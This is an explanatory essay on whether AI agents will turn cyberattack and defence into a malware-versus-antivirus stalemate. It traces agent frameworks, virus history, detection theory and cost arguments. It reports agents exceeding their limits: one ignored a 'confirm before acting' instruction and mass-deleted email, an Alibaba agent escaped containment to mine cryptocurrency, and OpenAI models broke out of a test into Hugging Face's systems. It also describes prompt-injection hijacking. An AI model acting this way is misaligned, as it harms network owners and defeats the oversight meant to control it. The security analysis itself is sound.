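# AI agents in cyberattack and cyberdefence: will the contest follow the pattern of malware and antivirus?

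## What an AI agent is and how a cyberattack proceeds

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, uses software to carry it out, reads the result and chooses again, until it reaches a goal set by a person or group, called its operator. A language model is a program trained on text to produce more text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2025, operators have used agents to attack other people's computer networks, and companies have used agents to defend networks. Skilled people and two older kinds of program, malware and antivirus, used to do this work. Malware is software written to harm or misuse a computer, and includes viruses and worms. Antivirus recognises malware by its code or behaviour and blocks it.

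### The agent loop

A language model on its own can only write. If asked about a broken link on a website, it can explain how to look for the link but can't look for it itself. Simon Willison, co-creator of the Django web framework, describes a programming agent as "LLM + system prompt + tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model and the system prompt is a set of standing instructions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains in detail how these parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

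Suppose the operator is a small museum and the goal is to find and fix the broken link on its visitors' page. The ordinary software around the model puts this goal into a prompt, together with the standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as one that opens a web address and others that read and edit files. The model first replies with a plan to list the links, try each one, and correct any that fail. (Codex has a tool just for updating the plan.) The model then makes a tool call. It cannot open a web page, so it writes a request to open one, and the software carries out the request and adds the text of the page to the end of the prompt. The model receives the whole prompt again, now with the plan and the page included, and writes its next request.

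Eleven links work. The twelfth, to the opening hours, returns "not found". The model had planned to correct the address but doesn't have the right one, so it changes the plan and searches the site's files for the opening hours, which it finds under a new name. It requests an edit to the link, requests the page again to check that the link now works, and writes a message to the museum saying so. The loop ends because this reply contains no tool call.

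The model retains nothing of the task between calls, so the software sends the full history every time and the prompt grows with each step. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes. Every model has a context window, a limit on the amount of text it can handle in one call. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. This loses some information, which can cause a long task to go wrong.

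The twelfth link matters most for security. When a conventional script meets an error its author did not foresee, it stops or repeats the failed step forever. An agent reads the error message and tries something else, whether the obstacle is a renamed file or a rejected password.

### What a framework adds

The software around the model is the agent framework. It determines what the model can access, what information it keeps from earlier sessions, and who must approve its actions. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents and security, criticises most of this work for still concentrating on the model, which is a core part of an agent but not all of it.

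Memory is the simplest addition. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how one popular framework handles it. Hermes Agent keeps two files that go into every prompt, one on the user's preferences and one on workflows and lessons learned. It also keeps a searchable database of old conversations. When the agent has worked on a problem for a long time and judges it solved, it saves the method as a "skill", a file of instructions for the next such task. A background program archives skills that have gone unused for more than 90 days.

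Tools let the model act, and a sub-agent is in effect another tool, an agent that receives part of the task and reports back. O'Reilly's *Loop Engineering* describes a layer on top of the basic loop that starts the agent on a timer, creates helper agents and supplies it with new work. Products now include these functions, which programmers had to write themselves a year earlier. Hermes Agent can also pass its finished work to a second model, which judges whether the goal has been met. If the second model finds that it hasn't, the loop starts again, up to a set number of turns.

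An approval prompt pauses the agent's loop until a person agrees to an action. How much protection this gives depends on whether the rule is written in the model's prompt or enforced by the framework. *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her email in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her rule was an instruction in the prompt, which a model may fail to follow. A framework that refuses to run the tool until somebody presses a button does not depend on the model following instructions. But the operator can usually turn this check off, and an attacker presumably would. *Auto-GPT open-sourced disaster*, a forum post of April 2023, quotes one early framework's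 warning that its "continuous mode", which anyone could turn on, was "potentially dangerous" and might "carry out actions you would not usually authorise".

### From Auto-GPT to Hermes Agent

That early framework was Auto-GPT, which Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, published on 30 March 2023. It connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, to the internet and an external memory, and had the model write and rank its own next tasks. BabyAGI appeared within days. Its author, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had first wanted GPT-4 to run a whole company without people. According to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Nakajima's original version did not execute the tasks it wrote; other programmers added that ability.

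The programs were very popular but not much use. Auto-GPT collected 82,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub in a few weeks. Asked what it had achieved, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi, in *On AutoGPT*) answered "absolutely nothing", then softened this to some help with market research. It lost track of its goal, went round in circles and left work half done. VentureBeat's *As AI agents like Auto-GPT speed up generative AI race* quotes an estimate by Daniel Jeffries, formerly of the AI company Stability AI, that Auto-GPT's reasoning failed 15 to 30 percent of the time. If that figure applies to each step, which Jeffries did not specify, and the agent never recovers from a mistake, a ten-step task would succeed about one time in five at the lower failure rate (0.85^10 is about 0.20) and about one time in 35 at the higher. On the same assumptions, a cyberattack would succeed even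 less often, because it takes many more than ten steps.

The loop has changed little since. The models improved at planning several steps ahead, checking their own earlier output and using tools, and in 2025 many software developers took up coding agents such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. It is free, runs continuously on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat applications such as WhatsApp, and acts without waiting for a prompt. In February 2026 the New York laboratory Nous Research released Hermes Agent, which it advertises as "The Agent That Grows With You" (*Hermes Desktop*, 2026). Within a few months Hermes Agent had overtaken OpenClaw on one public ranking of daily use.

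### What people expected in 2023

People immediately saw criminal uses for these agents. Kahn pointed out that programs that write and run code could conduct cyberattacks or fraud, and quoted the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who could easily imagine such agents becoming difficult to control. One early user gave Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and named the result ChaosGPT. It ran a few searches on nuclear weapons and posted a tweet. Although the attempt came to nothing, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* argued that once an AI is capable of severe harm, a single person asking for it is enough. Mowshowitz thought it was better for people to build agents while the models were still weak than to encounter capable ones all at once later.

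Forecasts of AI's effect on hacking differed widely. Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said in April 2023 that AI would not automate all attacks within the next year but would "optimize the workflow" of people who used it. *CHAT Diplomacy*, an essay that quotes Joyce, estimated that the cost of a range of attacks would fall between tenfold and a thousandfold, but offered no measurements to support this.

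Security Affairs' *LLM meets Malware* (June 2023) described a laboratory prototype and predicted a new class of "AI-powered autonomous threat" modelled on BabyAGI and Auto-GPT. *An Attacker's Dream?* (Pa Pa, Tanizaki and colleagues, 2023) concluded that ChatGPT and Auto-GPT had the potential to produce malware despite their safety controls. In summer 2023, the security company HYAS presented EyeSpy, which it called fully autonomous AI malware. Kosinski's *Defend against AI malware* reports that Ruben Boonen of IBM attributed much of the talk about AI malware to hype.

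For a while Boonen looked right. ThreatDown's *The State of Malware 2025* (2025) says that the security industry expected major disruption after ChatGPT and that "nothing happened", or almost nothing, but it predicted that agents would bring the delayed disruption. In March 2025, Axios' *Malware's AI time bomb* (2025) reported that experts still disagreed about how soon autonomous attacks would arrive. The sceptics were right about the agents of 2023, but those agents failed because their models weren't good enough, and models have since improved.

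### Flaws, repairs and the stages of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its settings, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. For most of the history of computing, turning a vulnerability into an exploit took expert labour. A patch is a change to the software that repairs the vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could repair it, who have therefore had zero days to do so. Agents can work for attackers or defenders. On the defensive side, Anthropic's Claude Code Security searches a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes patches for a person to review.

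An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Most of the strongest models run instead on the developer's own machines, where the company can apply safeguards by training them to refuse harmful requests, filtering what goes in and out, and closing customers' accounts. Someone who runs a downloaded model can remove these safeguards or do without them. The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn in 2023 that agents might one day run on free models as capable as GPT-4. Hermes Agent now works with many models, including ones that run on the user's own computer.

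An exploit by itself is not yet a successful attack. Intrusions usually pass through five stages, though attackers often go back and repeat some of them:

- **Survey:** the attacker learns what machines, programs and people the target has.
- **Entry:** the attacker gets into one machine, through a vulnerability, a guessed password or a deceptive email.
- **Stolen credentials:** the attacker collects passwords and digital keys that other machines will accept.
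- **Movement between machines:** the attacker uses those credentials to reach the servers that matter.
- **Theft or damage:** the attacker copies data, locks it up for ransom or stops something from working.

Krebs on Security explains that breaking into a victim's network is typically easier than moving through it and plundering its important servers and databases. Every network is laid out differently, so the intruder has to look around, try things and change course. The agent loop does this sort of work, which a fixed script does badly.

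### Three things that go by the name of AI attack

In the mildest case, an AI advises an attacker, who still has to carry out the attack. An Amazon report of February 2026, for example, describes a hacker who gave a model the layout of a victim's network and asked for a plan to get further in. Such advice may let attackers do things beyond their own skill.

An agent can also carry out an attacker's plan. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) cites a case from August 2025 in which, by Anthropic's account, a criminal used Claude to survey networks, break into them, collect credentials and work out how much money to extort. The crime was still the human's idea. An attacker can also hijack someone else's agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. The agent is then following the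 attacker's plan, which its owner did not ask for.

An agent can also attack without being asked to. IBM's podcast episode *AI code security* discusses a report by the Chinese company Alibaba that one of its agents had broken out of containment and begun mining cryptocurrency, that is, using computing power to earn digital money. Schneier on Security's *The Coming AI Hackers* had already described AI hacking that needs no "evil intent on the part of anyone". When something blocks the agent's goal, the loop tries another route, as it did with the museum's opening hours, but here the route runs through somebody else's computer. Yue's lost email is not quite the same kind of case, because the agent ignored her instruction but already had access to her inbox and broke into nothing.

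Advice and execution differ by degree, and one intrusion can involve both. There is a sharper distinction between attacks that someone ordered and attacks that nobody did. An ordered attack has a person with a motive behind it, whom the police can look for and a government can threaten. If nobody ordered the attack, there is only an operator who wanted the agent to do a different job and may well learn of the attack after everyone else.

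### The question and four views

Malware and antivirus are the obvious precedent for a contest in which both attackers and defenders have agents. In that contest, attackers and defenders have been responding to each other for decades, and neither side has won. The central question is whether the use of agents will change that pattern.

One view is that AI agents will continue the pattern of malware and antivirus, with attackers and defenders adapting to each other in what Xu and colleagues call a "continuous arms race". CETaS's *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports a similar expectation among some experts, who think that only AI defences will stop AI-made malware. *CHAT Diplomacy* argues instead that attackers gain most, because the cost of attacking falls faster than the cost of finding and repairing every flaw and distributing the fixes. Others hold that defenders gain most in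 the end, since they can search their own software for vulnerabilities before anyone else sees it. The security writer Bruce Schneier sketches this future in Oberhaus's *Prepare for AI Hackers* (2023). The last view is that self-directed agents are unlike malware, because they can pursue goals that no attacker gave them and change their methods faster than people can respond. *Agentic Mess*, a cautionary story from a 2023 research camp, depicts self-copying agents of this kind, in which every new detector leaves behind only the copies it cannot recognise.

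## The view that attackers and defenders will keep adapting, as with malware and antivirus

People who expect the old pattern to continue argue that attackers will look for ways around any defence that works and defenders will study any attack that succeeds, so neither side will win permanently. Agents may speed up this exchange, but both sides can use them. *How big a cybersecurity threat are the latest AI models, really?* (Hulick, 2026) describes new models as accelerating a "game of cat-and-mouse". The best evidence for this view is the history of computer viruses, in which attackers and defenders have already adapted to each other several times.

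### From Creeper to polymorphic viruses

In the early 1970s a program called Creeper copied itself across the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed the message "I'm the creeper, catch me if you can!" Scientific American calls it the first computer virus. It did no harm, but it prompted somebody to write the first antivirus program, Reaper, which removed it.

This curiosity grew into an industry with the personal computer. Nachenberg, an engineer at Symantec, which sold antivirus software, described how viruses and antivirus software then developed in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (1997). Around 1990 only a handful of PC viruses existed, and many people thought they were an urban myth. By November 1996 there were more than 10,000 for DOS, then a common PC operating system.

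The early viruses attached identical copies of themselves to other programs. An analyst with one copy could pick out a signature, a sequence of bytes that was unique to the virus and present in every infection, and the antivirus program searched files for it. Searching whole files for hundreds of signatures was very slow on the machines of the time, so engineers limited the search to the places where viruses were usually found. Almost all viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of a file, so a scanner could find most of them by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. Later scanners went straight to the instruction where a program starts running, because a virus usually took control there.

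Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus scrambles its body with a different key for each infection, so the copies no longer look alike. Because scrambled code can't run, each copy also has to carry a short unencrypted routine that unscrambles the rest. This routine stayed the same from one infection to the next, so antivirus firms wrote signatures for it instead. It might contain only 10 or 15 distinctive bytes, which raised the risk of a false alarm on an innocent program. As a second check, the scanner tried some simple decryptions and looked for a virus underneath, a technique engineers called x-raying.

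The next step was the polymorphic virus, which writes a new unscrambling routine each time it spreads. The routines all do the same job with different instructions. Some of these viruses could generate billions of billions of billions of versions, and left no fixed sequence for a scanner to find. At first the antivirus firms wrote a separate detection program by hand for each polymorphic virus. Each program took days or months of skilled work, slowed the scanner and produced more false alarms. Many firms lacked the resources to do this for what was still a small minority of viruses.

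Their eventual answer, generic decryption, relied on the fact that a polymorphic virus must decrypt itself before it can do anything else. The antivirus program runs a suspect file in a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and periodically searches the simulated memory for the signatures of known viruses. If the file contains a polymorphic virus, "the virus does all the decryption work for the antivirus program," as Nachenberg put it, and the signature becomes visible.

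It is hard to know when the scanner should stop running a program. If it ran every program for five minutes, it would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but nobody would put up with the wait. If it stopped after 15 instructions, it would miss a virus that began with some padding. Virus writers could also exploit differences between the simulated computer and real ones. To cover every type of processor, the scanner would have to run each file about 20 times. Nachenberg knew of classes of polymorphic virus that the method could not detect, and thought they might be no harder to write than the existing ones.

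Nachenberg judged that antivirus firms were "far from winning" the war but had the current battle under control. A virus writer often spent weeks or months building a good polymorphic virus, while a researcher using generic decryption could add detection for it in minutes or hours. In a later talk, *Computer Virus-AntiVirus Co-evolution*, Nachenberg attributed new kinds of virus mainly to the arrival of popular new computing platforms to attack and to progress in antivirus technology itself.

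### Worms, and detection by behaviour

Generic decryption still depends on a signature, so it finds only viruses that somebody has already analysed. To catch new ones, antivirus programs also began to watch running software and interrupt it when it behaved like typical malware, for example by altering other programs. A virus writer can change a virus's code without limit but can't remove its ability to infect, because that is what makes it a virus.

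Around 2000 the main threat became the worm, which spreads from machine to machine over a network without attaching itself to another program. In January 2003 the worm SQL Slammer scanned over 90 percent of the internet and infected essentially every vulnerable machine in less than ten minutes, too fast for any analyst to write and distribute a signature. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that an investment bank cut itself off from the internet for a week on its security team's advice. Healey also cites an estimate that worms cost the world economy more than $250 billion, in 2025 dollars, between 1999 and 2004.

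Changes to software, rather than better scanning, ended the age of worms. Slammer and the other worms Healey dealt with all exploited flaws in Microsoft's products, and customers and policymakers pressed the company to change how it made software. Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features, and its security engineers spent two months retraining 8,500 employees to design secure software. TrustedSec's *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, a security consultancy's blog post, lists similar changes. Computers came with firewalls switched on, browsers dropped plugins such as Flash and Java, and Windows gained protections that made exploits harder to develop and less reliable.

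Attackers then turned to functions that offices could not do without, such as scripts, macros in documents and the operating system's own administrative tools. Many of these methods are still in use. They are effective against behavioural detection because an intruder using the administrator's tools behaves much like the administrator.

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Fred Cohen, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) that no antivirus program, however sophisticated, could end the contest. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs and makes them infectious in turn. A journal version (Cohen, 1987) brought the subject to a wider academic audience.

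Suppose someone has built a perfect virus detector, D, which always finishes and correctly labels any program "virus" or "not a virus". Then someone could write a program, C, that contains a copy of D and runs it on C itself. If D labels C "virus", C does nothing further, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D labels C "not a virus", C infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist. Computer scientists call a problem of this kind undecidable.

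Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* reaches the same result from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Evans takes any program P, diverts any changes it makes to files into a temporary copy in case P is itself a virus, and adds an instruction at the end to infect a file. The combined program infects a file only if P stops. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The argument also works if the last instruction steals a password or wipes a disk, so it covers malware in general and would cover an attacking agent's software too.

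These proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, which has finite memory, a detector could in theory run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state and began repeating itself. This is impractical because the number of possible states is too large. Evans points out that even a very cheap computer has 16 kilobytes of memory, which can be in 2^131,072 different states, far more than there are atoms in the known universe.

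The theorem implies that every detector must make some mistakes, but they could be rare, so detection can still be useful. A detector could avoid missing any virus by flagging every program, or avoid false alarms by flagging none, and antivirus firms choose a point in between that their customers will tolerate. Cohen suggested raising an alarm when events that are rare in normal use pass a threshold. Attackers who learn the threshold can stay below it, but only by working slowly, which helps the defender somewhat.

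Evans adds that a defence does not have to judge a program before it runs. It can limit which files the program may change, or stop it in the middle of a forbidden act, and Evans sees no theoretical reason why such a system could not be perfect. This seems to contradict Cohen, who concluded that exact detection by behaviour is also undecidable. The two views are easier to reconcile using Cohen's own example of a compiler, a program that turns written code into working software. A compiler may properly produce a new version of itself, and whether it is spreading a virus depends on the code it receives. A monitor can block every act on a list, but someone has to write a list that stops attacks and permits ordinary work, which Evans also regards as the hard part.

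Cohen observed that for any virus there is a detector that catches it, and for any detector there is a virus that evades it. This suggested "a balance of coexistent viruses and defenses", in which each virus could damage only part of a system and each defence could stop only some viruses. It is an early statement of the view that neither side wins. But Cohen thought the balance depended on users having different defences, because a single virus might defeat a defence that everyone shared. Since both viruses and defences could evolve, Cohen considered the eventual result unclear in all but the simplest cases.

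The theorem also supports only half of the view. It rules out a final victory for defenders through detection, but it doesn't limit how much attackers can gain. The evidence that attackers will not win outright comes from history, in which defenders have so far always found a response they could afford.

### The same argument applied to agents

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for network defenders, interprets the event much as an antivirus veteran might. The agent used exposed credentials and zero-days to reach a database, a sequence defenders would recognise. The article says, "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." It gives defenders long-standing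 advice to isolate any system that runs untrusted code, give each account only the access it needs, replace credentials often, and watch for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human".

Some of the Storm Center's other reasons for calm are weaker. It recommended treating OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it, although Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI did. It also noted that the strongest models could solve only about 10 to 20 percent of tasks in exploitation tests, but that was measured in mid-2026 and offers little assurance about later models. Neither point affects its main observation that the methods were familiar.

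The use of familiar methods may not be reassuring. The Storm Center concluded that AI was changing the economics of attacks, meaning their speed, scale and cost of entry, but "not rewriting their physics". Yet Nachenberg attributed the truce of 1997 to economics. Antivirus firms held their ground because they could counter in hours a virus that had taken weeks to write. An attacker who can do ordinary things with a hundredth of the effort could upset that arrangement without inventing new methods.

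Defenders have been changing their methods too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation that runs the Storm Center, recommends planting large numbers of fake credentials and systems, since agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. If this becomes common, attackers will presumably build agents better at spotting fakes, and defenders will have to adapt again.

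The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general case for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argued that the main defences against misuse of AI should be "downstream" of the model, where attacks arrive. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or access. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a thief. Email filters, browser warnings, operating system protections and staff training can all stop the attack without the model having to make that distinction. Companies developed these defences over decades against human attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen them against AI rather than start again.

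They also argued that AI helps defenders look for flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Google, for instance, had added language models to its tools for fuzzing, which means testing a program by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. They thought people could shift the balance between attack and defence by investing in defence. But they warned that if a few AI models come to underlie most applications, a flaw in one of them could let an attack spread just as widely as the Windows worms of the 2000s, which spread so far because so many machines ran the same software. Cohen made a similar point about variety.

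The argument about phishing is now weaker than the rest of the essay because it assumes that the attacker's own software holds the plan and the model is given only one innocent-looking step. An agent that conducts a whole intrusion has the plan and may have plenty of context, unless the operator carefully divides the work. The model's developer therefore has more chance to intervene than the essay suggested. Mail filters and short-lived credentials remain as useful as before.

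Kapoor and Narayanan have since become less confident about the outcome. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), they wrote that advances in agents might plausibly upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. They said that nobody could yet be certain, but that there was enough evidence to justify urgent action. They also acknowledged that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They still think that intervention can tilt the balance towards defenders, but they no longer assume that defenders already have the advantage.

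Other researchers have found it hard to establish which side AI favours. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that AI could change the balance in ways that are "both significant and difficult to measure". If so, the old pattern could break down some time before anyone could show that it had.

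### How far the comparison holds

Antivirus firms had two advantages over virus writers. They could study one copy of a virus and send the remedy to millions of machines, and the people writing new viruses worked at human speed.

Defenders can still share remedies for some software. According to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, if defensive AI systems exchange what they learn, a discovery by one of them "can quickly spread to everyone using the affected software." This works well for software that its maker updates centrally, but it can be very slow elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, estimates that a modern team running automated cloud systems may patch in hours, while a team with an old application installed by hand may need months. A factory may have to stop production to patch. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute.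 Defense Scales with Committees*, describes a Windows XP machine still running at a busy airport because its software depends on something older than the iPhone. Healey writes that organisations take an average of 243 days to patch a vulnerability, and that medical devices, satellites and home routers often fall outside the usual protections.

A patch is also riskier to send out than a signature. A new signature adds an entry to a list and normally leaves other software alone, whereas a patch changes software that people are using. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes this point in remarks reported by Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A faulty patch can cut off a company's remote access and cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh the decision and take responsibility for it.

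Agents also differ from viruses in what defenders can learn from a single attack. Signatures worked because a virus carried the same body into every machine, even if it was scrambled on the way. An agent can write new commands for each victim and may run on the attacker's own computer, leaving little or no hostile code behind to scan. Defenders who study the intrusion will learn which vulnerability the agent used and roughly how it proceeded. That information is worth sharing, but it is less specific than a signature and probably won't identify the next attack as reliably.

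Defenders have also largely lost their other advantage, the slowness of attackers. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed* points out that most of the agent's roughly 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion led nowhere, and that a human attacker could not keep up such a rate for days. SANS says AI gains higher privileges and moves between machines at about 47 times the speed of human benchmarks. That number comes from a promotional page and combines research by several organisations, so it is best taken as a rough indication.

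Malware has moved at machine speed before, and Slammer was faster than any agent yet described. But Slammer repeated a single attack, and a machine with the right patch was safe from it. The slow part of the old contest was invention. Virus writers spent weeks on a new disguise after antivirus firms learned to detect the last one. An agent can change its approach during an attack, within minutes of meeting an obstacle, which only a person could do twenty years ago.

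Defenders have also sped up, but unevenly. AI produced the first alerts at Hugging Face and helped the company's staff analyse a record too long to work through by hand, so detection and analysis can keep pace in at least some cases. Repairs take longer when they need a person's approval or a halt to production, and a stalemate between two sides using AI would have to hold despite that delay.

So far, the evidence seems to fit the view that the two sides will keep adapting. Martin reports that software makers issued patches at record rates in the months after June 2026, and that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. But we would see the same thing if criminals were merely slow to adopt the new tools. Even if the view is right, it implies less safety than it may seem to. The years of the great worms were part of the same long stalemate, and they cost $250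 billion. Healey expects AI to bring back something like those years. He thinks software could become safer, but only after "years of hell" in which defenders find and repair the old flaws.

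## The view that attackers gain most

Some security specialists doubt that defenders can keep up with attackers who use AI agents. Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier argue this starkly in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, their October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security. They think the balance has long favoured attackers and that agents "threaten to tip the scales completely". In their view, software owners can no longer count on having time to install a patch after a vulnerability becomes known, or on attackers being unable to exploit a flaw whose details nobody has published. They add that agents might find new vulnerabilities during an intrusion, work that people had to do months ahead.

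They argue that an agent is useful to a criminal if it excels in speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if it falls short of an expert hacker in other respects. They expect agents eventually to excel in all four. They think average criminals would gain most, because AI can turn "rare expertise into commodity capabilities". They raise the possibility of a "singularity event for cyber attackers", but end by admitting that attacks may not develop as they fear.

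In August 2026, after discovering that agents had broken into Taiwanese government systems, the Israeli AI company Dream concluded that the cost of a competent attack "has collapsed" while the cost of defending against one has not (Liu, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*).

In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) describe three changes in the threat. Attackers can leave decisions to software, one person can run hundreds or thousands of agents at once, and victims' own AI systems become targets. To illustrate the scale, they cite Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026 and within days had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, run by about 17,000 people. They think hospitals, utilities and town governments are the most exposed, because these have few technical staff and little capacity to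 recover. They concede that the most advanced agents still struggle with long-term planning and with recovering from errors. The best-known AI-run campaign of 2025 was the work of a capable state-linked group, so in their view it did not show the "full democratization" of hacking.

### When an attack pays

The claim about cost can be written as a formula. An attack pays, on average, when

p × Y > C

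where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, Y is the money a success yields, and C is the cost of an attempt.

In a hypothetical attack, each attempt has a 2 percent chance of yielding $2,000, so it brings in $40 on average. If an attempt takes $500 of a skilled person's time, the attacker loses $460 on average and will leave such targets alone. If an agent can do it for $5, the attacker gains $35 on average. A thousand attempts would then cost $5,000 and bring in about $40,000 from about 20 victims.

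The victims are equally careful in both cases. At $500 an attempt, the attacker has to succeed one time in four to break even, so people with quite weak security are safe. At $5, the attacker breaks even with one success in 400 attempts. To be safe again, the victims would have to cut the chance of success from 2 percent to below 0.25 percent.

The underlying idea comes from *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), which argues that most internet users escape harm each year despite weak security because anyone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average. Many attacks that would work on some victims lose money overall. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. An agent could probably do that research very cheaply, so some attacks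 that were unprofitable in 2011 may now make money.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states the condition more generally and calls cost the "principal brake" on attackers. Herley includes the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of research, reports that GPT-4 could exploit known vulnerabilities for a few dollars each, less than human labour would cost, but that price covers only the break-in.

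Criminals have mostly ignored obscure software for a similar reason. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that an attacker pays once to develop an exploit and can then use it on everyone who runs the program. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. If language models can find simple flaws cheaply, the less popular program becomes worth attacking too.

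Carlini and colleagues also expect models to let criminals tailor an attack to each of many victims, which used to take too much labour. They tested how well models could find valuable information in a standard research collection of emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70 percent of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95 percent correct. Running the conventional tool on the whole collection cost $1.50, while the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. In May 2025 the researchers thought some of their attacks were still too expensive for wide use, but they expected prices to keep falling.

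Agents reduce C more reliably than they increase Y. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million. Herley explains that stolen bank passwords seldom turn into money, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers. Thieves therefore need accomplices, often unwitting ones, to send the money on by a route that banks can't reverse, and each accomplice can make only one or two transfers. Cheaper break-ins don't provide more accomplices. Blackmail doesn't need them, and Carlini and colleagues think a model that reads a victim's files could work out what that person would pay most to keep private. The formula doesn't cover spies and saboteurs, who want something other than money.

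### One opening against every alarm

An older argument is that an attacker needs only one opening, while a defender has to close them all. If a company has 100 possible ways in and each has a 99 percent chance of being secure, the chance that all are secure is about 37 percent (0.99^100). An attacker whose agents are cheap to run can try every one.

Bejtlich's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) is probably the best reply. Once inside, the intruder has to avoid every alarm, because the defender needs to notice only one sign of the intrusion to begin a response. By the same arithmetic, an intruder who must take 30 steps, each with a 10 percent chance of raising an alarm, has only about a 4 percent chance of finishing unnoticed (0.9^30). Bejtlich adds that larger intrusions are more likely to be noticed.

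Both calculations assume that the chances are independent, which is often untrue. An intruder who looks like an administrator may get past all 30 alarms for the same reason. Bejtlich's reply also depends on defenders seeing what happens on their machines, which security teams often don't control. Still, his reply applies well to agents that try thousands of things, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step intrusion but struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. That model dates from April 2026, and later ones may do better.

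Herley has a different objection to the argument that an attacker needs only one opening. If every user had to block every possible attack, everyone would be hacked every day, because hardly anyone takes all the precautions. Most people escape because nobody is trying to attack them in particular. Even if there were two million cybercriminals, two billion internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one. This objection was stronger when each targeted attack needed a person's attention. If each criminal can run a thousand agents, there would be enough agents to target every user.

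### The shortage of skilled people

Csernatoni and Pawlak write in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that operations today are often limited by the number of people who can plan them and adapt them in real time, citing Jon Bateman's analysis of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine. They expect that if agents can do this planning and adapting, states with few hackers of their own could run sophisticated intrusions with a handful of operators.

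Defenders are also short of people, and AI makes their labour cheaper too. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, cite an estimate by the professional association ISC2 that the world lacks 4.7 million cybersecurity workers. They still expect attackers to benefit first, and their account of cURL, a networking tool used by billions of devices, helps explain why. The project used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities. Then language models began producing plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist. The share of valid reports fell from a long-term 15 percent to 5 percent in 2025, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying. The reports have since become much better and the maintainers use AI tools themselves, but they now spend several hours a day on good reports. AI has made flaws easier to find, but people still have to deal with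 them. Happe and colleagues think defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run.

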